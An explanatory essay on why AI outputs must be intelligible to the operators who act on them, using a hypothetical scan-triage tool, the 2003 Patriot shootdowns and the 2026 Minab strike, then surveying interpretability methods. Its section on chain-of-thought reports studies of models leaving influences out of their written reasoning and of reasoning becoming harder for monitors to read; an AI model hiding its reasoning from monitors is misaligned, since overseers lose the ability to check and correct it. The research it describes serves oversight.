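# Intelligibility of AI decisions for human operators as an ethical requirement

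## What does it mean for an AI system to be intelligible to its operator?

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), a system is intelligible to a person who can understand it well enough to use it responsibly. The demand for intelligibility mainly concerns trained staff who act on a system's output, such as doctors, soldiers, air traffic controllers and judges. Many ethical codes and some laws now include some form of this demand. It became pressing because many current AI systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot in practice trace how the input led to the output. A deep neural network, for example, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and often even its developers cannot tell which features of a case determined the result.

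Suppose a hospital runs every head CT scan through an AI tool before anyone looks at it. When the tool detects what looks like bleeding, it moves the scan to the top of the worklist, outlines the suspect area and displays a score from 0 to 100. A trained reader, usually a radiologist, then opens the scan and decides whether the patient is bleeding. The tool's makers tested it only on adults. It tends to mistake small calcium deposits for bleeding, because they look as bright as fresh blood, and it misses some thin bleeds along the inside of the skull. The reader can overrule the tool at any time, but cannot inspect the millions of numbers behind the score and would learn little from them on a busy night shift.

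### The operator and the other people around a system

The reader in this invented hospital is the tool's operator, a trained person who uses an AI system's output in their work and can accept the output, reject it or stop the system. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) separates five roles among the people with a stake in such a system: developers, the professionals who make decisions with it, the managers who choose to adopt it, the people who receive the decisions, and regulators. Auditors, who check a system's record or investigate an accident, are closest to regulators. Cheon speaks of roles because one person can hold several, as when an executive helps to write a hiring program and then uses it to pick staff. The roles are even less distinct in medicine, where the doctor diagnoses the disease while the patient accepts or refuses the treatment. But the patient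 does not operate the scan tool and cannot dismiss a false flag.

Much of the public argument about explaining AI concerns people affected by a single decision, such as an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan so they can contest the refusal. An operator uses the same tool day after day and has to act on each output before anyone knows whether it is right.

### Four words that authors use loosely

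Transparency is the extent to which a system's makers disclose its code, training data, tests and purpose. Technical interpretability is the degree to which specialists can trace how a model's internal parts and inputs produce its outputs, and the term also covers their methods for doing so. An explanation is information given with an output about why the system produced it, such as a heat map showing which parts of a scan most affected the score. A system is intelligible to a given operator if that operator can understand it well enough to use it responsibly. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a company could publish all the code for a tool that reads scans and add a heat map to every flag, and the operator might still not know that nobody had tested the tool on children.

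Authors do not keep to these definitions, or to any others. In chemistry, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Chemical Research and Development* says that people use all these terms "interchangeably and inconsistently". The scoping review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* covered 33 papers, 29 of which raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability. Computer scientists distinguish between some of these words. They call a model interpretable if people can follow it as it stands, and explainable if it needs a second model, added afterwards, to account for it. The reviewed papers mostly ignored such distinctions and used the words for a shared moral concern about practitioners and patients. With such loose usage, a hospital that asks its supplier for "transparency" may receive source code when its staff needed a list of known failures.

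The chemistry paper defines intelligibility as a person's understanding of a model's function that doesn't require an explanation of its internal structure. This definition, taken from a review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, comes close to what an operator needs.

### A relation between a system, a person and a task

People often talk as if a model were simply intelligible or not, and a familiar argument against requiring intelligibility depends on this assumption. Let M be all the models a developer could build for a task, and let I be the models in M that people can understand. Since I is part of M, the best model in I can at most equal the best model in M, and because I is usually much smaller, its best model will usually do worse. Intelligibility then looks like an optional benefit that reduces accuracy.

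Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, find this argument superficially plausible but reject it. They say it wrongly treats accuracy as the only goal anyone could have. They also deny that intelligibility belongs to models in isolation. If they are right, we can't determine which models belong to the set I until we specify who has to understand the model and for what purpose. They group people by their goals and derive a different kind of understanding from each goal. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the scan tool.

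| Person | Goal | What the person needs to understand | With the scan tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Build, repair and improve the system | Its architecture, parameters, training and internal states | Why the network confuses calcium with blood, and how to retrain it |
| User, including the operator | Get a job done with the system | What its output means, and where it does and does not perform acceptably | That a flag on a calcium deposit is probably false |
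| Affected person | Protect their own interests | Which changes in the input would have changed the output | Whether lying still in the scanner would have changed the result |

A person can have one of these kinds of understanding and entirely lack another. Somebody may know that a program computes x² − y² from the inputs x and y, and so know how any change of input alters the output, without knowing which of infinitely many possible procedures the program follows. Zhou and Danks hold that the exact algorithm is almost always irrelevant to the user. But the user must know the system's operating limits, meaning the conditions and types of case for which its makers designed and tested it. A good overall test score does not provide this knowledge, because a user who knows only the score cannot tell whether the next case falls within those limits.

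Zhou and Danks expect this knowledge to be easy to provide, because much of it is already in design documents that developers need only translate for users. That seems optimistic for systems that learn from data. Design documents record what the developers intended and what they tested, so they can miss behavior nobody intended, such as the scan tool's reaction to calcium. Zhou and Danks admit that the documents help little where the testing was poor.

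Whether a system is intelligible depends on the person and the task as much as on the system. A radiologist with twenty years' experience will recognise a calcium deposit at once and discount the flag, while a trainee looking at the same outline may not know to do so. If the hospital uses the tool only to sort the worklist, the reader mainly needs to know that an unflagged scan can still contain a bleed and will wait longer. If a doctor wants to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can kill someone who is already bleeding, the reader needs to know exactly which bleeds the tool tends to miss. The same software could therefore be intelligible to the same reader for sorting scans but not for ruling out a bleed.

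### De Regt's criterion: foreseeing without calculating

Philosophers of science have a worked-out account of this sort of understanding. Scientists use theories whose equations nobody can solve in their head, but they still distinguish theories they understand from those they can only compute with. To capture the difference, de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, proposed a criterion that depends on context, so a theory can become or stop being intelligible over time. Henk de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), gives the precise wording. A theory T, in one or more of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in context C if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as a crowd of fast-moving molecules can tell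 without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Whether a scientist can do this depends on skill as well as on the theory.

*Unintelligible Artificial Intelligence and Virtue Ethics* (Khalili, 2023) applies the criterion to AI. It proposes that a person understands an AI system when they can recognise its characteristic consequences, including the morally relevant ones, without going through its computations. Causal reasoning, pictures of the important mechanisms and resemblances to more familiar systems can all provide this understanding.

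We can roughly test whether someone who reads scans understands the tool by showing them new scans with the tool switched off and asking what it would do with each. A reader who understands it will expect a false alarm on a calcium deposit and a possible miss on a thin bleed by the skull, and will refuse to guess about a six-year-old's scan. The reader need not predict whether the score will be 71 or 78. A mechanic who knows that a particular engine stalls in the cold has the same type of knowledge.

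The analogy has limits. De Regt's test is only a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so a theory that fails it may still be intelligible, because there may be other routes to understanding. Also, the physicist forecasts from a few principles, whereas a trained network gives the reader no principles to reason from. The reader's foresight may rest on a supplier's leaflet and a few hundred remembered cases, which one could fairly call familiarity rather than understanding. Familiarity may be enough for responsible use on ordinary days, but it fails when a case is unlike anything the reader has met, and it can become outdated overnight if the supplier retrains the network.

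Foresight matters because the operator acts on it. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that a system's output will be right, while reliance is the act of following that output. The two often occur together, but a tired reader may doubt a flag and still follow it because overruling the tool means writing a justification. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

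### How the demand arose

The demand that AI systems explain their decisions is about as old as medical AI. In 1973 G. A. Gorry reviewed work by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a program that advised doctors about acute kidney failure. Gorry was dissatisfied with the program even though it made good decisions. If experts were to use and improve such a program directly, Gorry wrote, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could understand, so that the expert could find and correct a faulty step.

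Gorry's paper impressed the Stanford researchers who were building MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for infections. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe describe the work in their 1984 chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. MYCIN applied rules that people had written. At first, a user could type a command to see the rule under consideration, translated into English. Later versions had a WHY command, which led step by step up the chain of reasoning to the program's main goal, and a HOW command, which led down its other branches. The team surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Buchanan and Shortliffe also stated the operator's requirement in nearly its modern form: doctors must understand what a program concluded and why, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they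 do with its advice.

They also listed acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation. These can conflict with understanding, since an explanation can persuade a doctor to follow bad advice. MYCIN had an advantage over the scan tool because it displayed the rule it was using, whereas a neural network contains no written rule to display.

Neural networks brought the question into politics. In April 2018 the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, called intelligible AI a "fundamental necessity". It accepted that full technical transparency was difficult and perhaps impossible for some systems, and often unhelpful. But it said that deploying a system with a substantial impact on someone's life was unacceptable unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The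 committee added that this might mean delaying the deployment of deep neural networks.

In its June 2018 *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*, the UK Government agreed that transparency was important but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the use of AI and deny patients an important part of their care. The health department objected that the recommendation was too broad, because many of the most valuable medical uses, including diagnostics, would rely on deep learning. It preferred techniques that reduce or avoid the problem, such as showing how much weight each input carried or what change in input would have altered the result.

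Read strictly, the committee's rule would have kept the scan tool out of the hospital, while the department's approach would have let it in with some extra information on the screen. Under either one, the person reading the scans still wouldn't know when to expect a mistake. *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for AI (The Alan Turing Institute), covers operators more clearly. It includes a separate task of preparing "implementers", the staff who use a system.

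The most influential formula, also from 2018, comes from the report of a European initiative called AI4People. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all. Most fitted under the four traditional headings of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. One recurring demand did not, and almost every document used a different name for it, such as "transparency", "accountability" or, in the House of Lords report, "intelligibility". Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle, "explicability", with two parts. Intelligibility answers "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" It is easy to satisfy one part and neglect the other. For example, a hospital can make the person reading the scans answerable for every one but give them no way to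 foresee the tool's errors.

Philosophers still disagree about the status of this principle. Some critics hold that explicability merely serves the other four, while *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* takes the opposite view. Cheon treats explicability as a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it, and thinks that accuracy in medical diagnosis can sometimes be weighty enough. The principle's wording raises a more practical problem for operators, because "How does it work?" is an engineer's question. Someone reading a flagged scan needs to know what the flag means and whether the tool tends to get that kind of scan wrong.

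## Why would it be wrong to have people act on AI output they do not understand?

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The crew operated a Patriot battery, an air defence unit whose computer sorts everything on its radar into aircraft and several kinds of missile. The symbol on their screen meant that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

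The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault the airmen did not know about. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and was so broad that a descending jet fitted it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

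Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, over central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The operators grew "increasingly confident" because each report seemed to confirm the others.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war, nine of which were missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared those nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. It judged that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

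The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. That information never reached operator training, and crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Engineers had written the Patriot's criteria and could read them, so it was not opaque in the way a neural network is, but it was still unintelligible to its crews, who could not foresee its typical errors.

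### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Other counts differ somewhat. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited in Air Force Times, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

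The evidence points to an American missile. Just Security describes footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base the same day, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. The US military also clearly used AI heavily in the campaign. Its Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir, combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets and weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

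Maven's role in this strike is not publicly known, and press accounts, many of them from unnamed officials, disagree. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that officials suspected ordinary human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In July The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-check old intelligence. By September the emphasis had changed, and IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation who blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relayed a Los Angeles Times account in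 which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. In October EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June). The Pentagon could settle much of this by releasing the findings of its investigation. Members of Congress demanded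 them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

The lesson depends on which account is correct. If the analyst's note never reached the people reviewing targets, they could not tell that the record was out of date, and showing them when it was last checked might have saved the school. If officials saw warnings and passed over them in a hurry, more information would have helped little. Minab shows how much can depend on what an operator knows, but until the findings are public, it is not proof that a lack of understanding caused the deaths.

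### Responsibility depends on what the operator could know

Philosophers commonly attach two conditions to moral responsibility for a harm. The person must have helped to cause it (the causal condition) and must have understood enough about what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, apply both to someone who supervises a delivery drone. To be responsible for a crash, the supervisor must have contributed to it, and must have understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it. An argument for intelligibility follows:

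1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have known that their action risked causing it.
2. Operators who cannot tell when a system is likely to be wrong cannot know when following it risks harm.
3. They are therefore not fully responsible for the harm when they follow a wrong output.
4. Organisations put operators in charge of such systems partly so that a person will be responsible.
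5. An organisation that gives operators a system they do not understand defeats its own purpose.

This argument mainly supports understanding the system in general, because an operator who knows its operating limits and typical errors can foresee trouble. The Patriot crews, for example, needed to know that a descending jet with a dead transponder could look like a missile, but they did not need to know the system's code.

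One objection is that ignorance does not always excuse. Someone who drives a lorry without learning how its brakes work is responsible for a resulting crash, and one could say the same of an operator who knowingly relies on a tool they do not understand. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) defend the related view that an operator is plausibly negligent if they follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that conflicts with its output. But they count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise the conflict with proper effort, which excludes evidence that workload or bad design puts out of practical reach.

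That qualification provides the best reply. We blame the lorry driver because they could have taken lessons or stayed out of the cab. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, poor communications and training that encouraged the wrong response. The people who could have told the crew what it did not know were those with the test results. Jovchevski and colleagues are harder on the crews, and write that investigations found operators had complied even though they could see that some displays were wrong. The published British and Defense Science Board summaries do not report this. If it is true, the crews bear more responsibility than those summaries suggest.

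The objection requires a change in the argument. An operator who acts in ignorance is sometimes still fully responsible, but in other cases the responsibility shifts to whoever kept them ignorant. An employer who wants the operator to be responsible must first give them the relevant knowledge.

### Meaningful human control needs someone who understands

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons well before there was an agreed account of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which cover the people and procedures around a machine as well as the machine itself. The first, "tracking", requires the whole arrangement to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear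 on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does.

Both conditions failed over Kuwait. The Army let batteries fire in self-defence because a missile might destroy them, but the software responded to a flight profile and a missing transponder signal, and that night a friendly jet matched both. The tracing condition failed because the people who had seen the test results took no part in the decision to fire, and the crew who made it did not know the results.

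Tracing requires someone to understand the system in general and their own role, but it does not require an explanation of each output. It also does not specify who that person must be, so a critic can use it to argue that operators need not understand anything. If a designer or a general can satisfy the condition, an army could leave its crews ignorant and still claim meaningful human control.

Whether that works depends on who is supposed to catch the mistakes. If a battery fires automatically, the officer who switches it to that mode needs to know when doing so is safe, and can set limits in advance. But if the army relies on the crew to stop a bad shot, a general's understanding won't stop it, because the general isn't looking at the screen. The system has to be intelligible to whoever has the job of intervening, which in the hospital with the scan tool is the person reading the scan.

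To have control, people also need time to use what they understand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Someone who knew every weakness of Maven could do little with that knowledge in a few seconds. But taking more time can be dangerous, since a Patriot crew that deliberates over every track in a heavy attack may be killed before it finishes. Commanders may reasonably choose speed in that case, but they give up some control by doing so and should answer for the choice.

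### Operators owe reasons to the people they harm

If you harm someone or expose them to a serious risk, you owe them a justification. They need it to contest mistakes and to judge whether you treated them fairly. In *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, Khalili (2023) gives the example of an AI system that Iran's science ministry planned to use in recruiting university staff. Khalili argues that applicants need to know the criteria so that they can assess the process. The operator is often the only person they can ask, and an operator who does not understand the output can tell them the result but not the reasons for it.

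Jovchevski and colleagues describe an imaginary loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. The AI tool labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the tool's training data contained too few people with this kind of income, but follows the label anyway and records a good general experience with the tool as the reason. That reason would justify refusing anybody, and it contains nothing about the applicant that the applicant could dispute.

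Here the operator needs to understand the individual output, at least well enough to know which facts about the case produced it and whether those facts are true. This can require little technical knowledge. Suppose an old record listed the Minab school as part of the naval base. Someone could explain, without following a model's arithmetic, that the records list the building as military and were last checked years ago, and someone could have tested that reason before the strike.

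Khalili also argues that opaque systems harm the operator's character. These systems work most smoothly for users who do not ask why, so they discourage people from asking, and people who stop asking become worse at noticing what matters morally. This is plausible, but Khalili argues from virtue ethics and offers no measurements of how operators change over time.

The usual objection is that human experts cannot always give reasons either. A radiologist may see that a scan looks wrong long before they can say why, and patients accept the judgement. The philosophers Scott Robbins and Nathan Wood, on different grounds, also doubt that operators need an explanation of each output. The institution can investigate afterwards and give a fuller answer than any operator could.

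A colleague can at least question the radiologist, who can look again and point to the part of the scan that seemed wrong. Institutional answers matter to bereaved families, but they come too late to prevent the harm, and sometimes they do not come. Nine months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had published none. Still, the argument for explaining individual outputs is weaker for some uses. A patient whose scan waited 20 minutes longer because the tool did not flag it can reasonably ask whether the tool works for patients like them, but it is less clear that they can demand to know which pixels mattered. The case for explaining an individual output is strongest when a decision singles someone out for serious harm and there is time to check.

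### It is unfair to blame operators for what they could not foresee

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that after an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did. The operator then protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. If it is unfair to blame someone for an error they could neither foresee nor prevent, an organisation has to make such errors foreseeable to its operators or stop blaming them.

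The Patriot crews mostly escaped formal blame. Investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The F/A-18 inquiry also ended without punishment. The first explanation inside the Army was still that the crews were at fault. The general who commissioned Hawley's study worried about operators' "lack of vigilance", and the work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its researchers traced the failures to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before, and warned against laying too much blame on crews who had, in one sense, done what the Army trained them to do.

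A human may well have made the final decision at Minab, but that would not show that the person had the means or the time to see that the target was a school.

Operators need to understand their own role, including which errors their employer expects them to catch, which ones they have no way to catch, and who is responsible for those. Without this knowledge, they cannot object to an impossible assignment before something goes wrong.

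If fairness to operators were the only concern, the Army could promise never to punish a crew that follows the system, without helping crews understand it. Nathan White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible for his son's death.

I would be enough for the operators, that is, but not for the dead.

If operators are immune from blame and responsibility does not move to someone else, nobody answers to the affected families for the mistake. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink". They attribute ethics sinks to design decisions about the technology and the institution, and deny that AI makes them inevitable. They point out that civil servants have long accepted narrow discretion in return for protection from blame,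 but that this bargain depends on a chain of accountable people above them. Their remedy includes clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system is working correctly. Fairness alone therefore lets an organisation either inform its operators or excuse them, but an organisation that also wants its operators to be answerable has to inform them.

Faas and colleagues tested how limiting operators' choices affects their sense of responsibility. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always available until the last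 round, when the researchers made every action lead to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash, although everyone had watched the drone through the same interface. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so they had not shifted responsibility to the people who built the system. It is less clear whether their ratings of the AI changed, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

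The single-action group also made better and faster decisions than the others. This is a problem for anyone who wants both accuracy and a responsible overseer, because accuracy in this task improved only when the overseer had no real choice. However, the participants were not trained operators, and no real drone was at risk. The researchers also varied how much choice people had rather than how well they understood the system, and they measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from the blame an employer or a court would assign.

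Every participant could reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as human oversight. A hospital gives its staff a choice that is not much better if it lets them overrule the scan tool but never tells them which flags tend to be false.

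## How does an operator's understanding differ from technical interpretability?

Hospital staff who use an AI tool to read scans mainly need to know when its score is likely to be wrong, so they can tell which flags to doubt. If the hospital asks the supplier how the tool works, the supplier's engineers could spend months tracing how the network turns a scan into a score and still have nothing useful to tell the staff.

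Researchers in technical interpretability use several methods to answer different questions. Some build models simple enough that people can see what rule the model follows. Others study opaque models, either by working out which inputs affected a particular output or by examining what parts of the network compute. People can also read the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers.

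### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model interpretable if its makers constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. Often this means using few variables, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. A judge could apply those rules by hand and would see at once that they ignore how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores it too.

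Rudin wants such models to replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions, and thinks they are rarely less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age. Recent tests have found some loss of accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, against 90.0% for a readable model that fits one curve per input. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested models on data from 21,574 donor kidneys. Where two readable models both certified a decision, their rules did about as well as an opaque model. Most of the readable models' extra error came from kidneys that only one of them certified, and those were harder for every model. Readable models may therefore lose little accuracy on routine cases and more on difficult ones, where an operator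 most wants help.

Readable models also take more work to build. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), they need considerable subject expertise built in to match an opaque model's accuracy. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to make a large language model partly readable by adding a layer of named concepts just before the output, so that a user can see which concepts contributed to a piece of text. Their model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Some of each prediction still bypasses the named concepts, and a list of concepts is much harder to take in than three rules.

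### Attributing an output to its inputs

Attribution methods start from a finished model and divide one output among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the scan tool uses only two inputs: a bright patch on the CT image that could be fresh blood, and a label in the file saying that the scan came from a portable scanner. The supplier runs the tool with each input present or absent and writes the score as a fraction, so that 70 becomes 0.70.

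| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Shadow only | 0.30 |
| Label only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

A Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount an input adds to the score over every order in which one could add the inputs. If the shadow comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30. If it comes after the label, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70. The supplier averages the two gains, and does the same for the label:

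- Shadow: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.20)] = 0.35
- Label: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.30)] = 0.25

The values add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70. With 20 inputs, there would be more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

An engineer should find the second value alarming. The label accounts for over 40% of the rise, although the type of scanner is not a sign of blood. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, and perhaps more of those patients were bleeding in the training data. If so, the network has learned a shortcut, a pattern that went along with bleeding in that data but may not do so elsewhere.

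A radiologist can't tell from these values whether the patient is bleeding. The shadow could be a real bleed, or a calcium deposit in a scan that ranked higher on the worklist because of the label. The label's influence may still be justified, because a radiologist who knows that a patient was too ill to move may reasonably be more suspicious. Zhou and Danks point out that something can change a system's output without being a cause in the world. For example, a symptom can change a program's diagnosis, even though removing the symptom would not cure the disease.

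Shapley values also do not show how inputs combine. A second tool could score 0.45 with the shadow alone and 0.35 with the label alone, and otherwise match the first. Its Shapley values would also be 0.35 for the shadow and 0.25 for the label. If the hospital flags scans that score above 0.40, the second tool flags the shadow on any scanner, while the first flags it only on a portable one. A reader who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell which tool they are using.

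Some designers nevertheless show attributions directly to operators. In *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) describe a simulation they built for a planned European combat aircraft system. A drone films the ground, software flags possible air defence vehicles, and the operator confirms each target, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. A heat map beside the video shows which parts of the image most influenced the software's result. The method that produces it, LIME, tests many altered versions of the image and fits a simple model to the results.

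Such a heat map could show an operator that the software had responded to a shed behind the vehicle. It is less useful when the software has responded to the vehicle but misidentified it. In Rudin's example, the heat maps for why a photo might show a husky and why it might show a flute look essentially the same, because a heat map shows which parts of an image affected the network's output but not how. Osswald and colleagues do not report testing whether their heat maps helped anyone reject a false target.

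### Studying a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's components work together to produce its output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes it as detailed, low-level understanding that may itself be complex. One tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from the network's internal activity. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at what activates it.

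In the scan tool, engineers might find a feature that responds equally to calcium and fresh blood. That would help explain the false alarms and suggest how to retrain the network. But they would have to check that the feature affects the score. As Madsen and colleagues note, a successful probe proves that the information is there, but not that the model uses it, and a feature can describe the model's activity well without causing anything. The engineers could switch the feature off and see whether the score for a calcium deposit falls.

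The labels are uncertain too. In *DECODE* (2026), experts labelled features with the help of several automated explainers and had no correct answers to check against. All of them relied mainly on interpretations that the explainers agreed on. This helped with ambiguous features but could anchor experts who consulted the consensus before forming their own view. Combining several experts' judgements gave better labels than any one expert did. Like operators, specialists who study opaque systems may therefore have to decide how far to follow automated advice that they cannot fully check.

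### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Of all the technical approaches, this one looks most like the explanation an operator would get from a colleague. A hospital's language model might write that the patient takes blood thinners, that the bright area on the scan is crescent-shaped and that a bleed is therefore likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading these steps offers an opportunity to catch a model that intends to misbehave, but that the method is imperfect and may be fragile.

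Models' written reasoning can leave out things that influenced their answers, and an operator who demands full disclosure may get worse advice. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in questions and checked whether the models mentioned them in their written reasoning. In one experiment, the models did so 51.4% of the time. Telling them to disclose hints raised this to 86.4%, but they also followed the hints more often, and the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

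Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing it out. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

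### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. An explanation can easily be one without the other. If the scan tool reported that the scanner label had raised its score, the explanation would be faithful but would sound like a fault. If it reported a bright band along the skull, the explanation would sound like a radiologist's reasoning but might not match how the tool produced the score.

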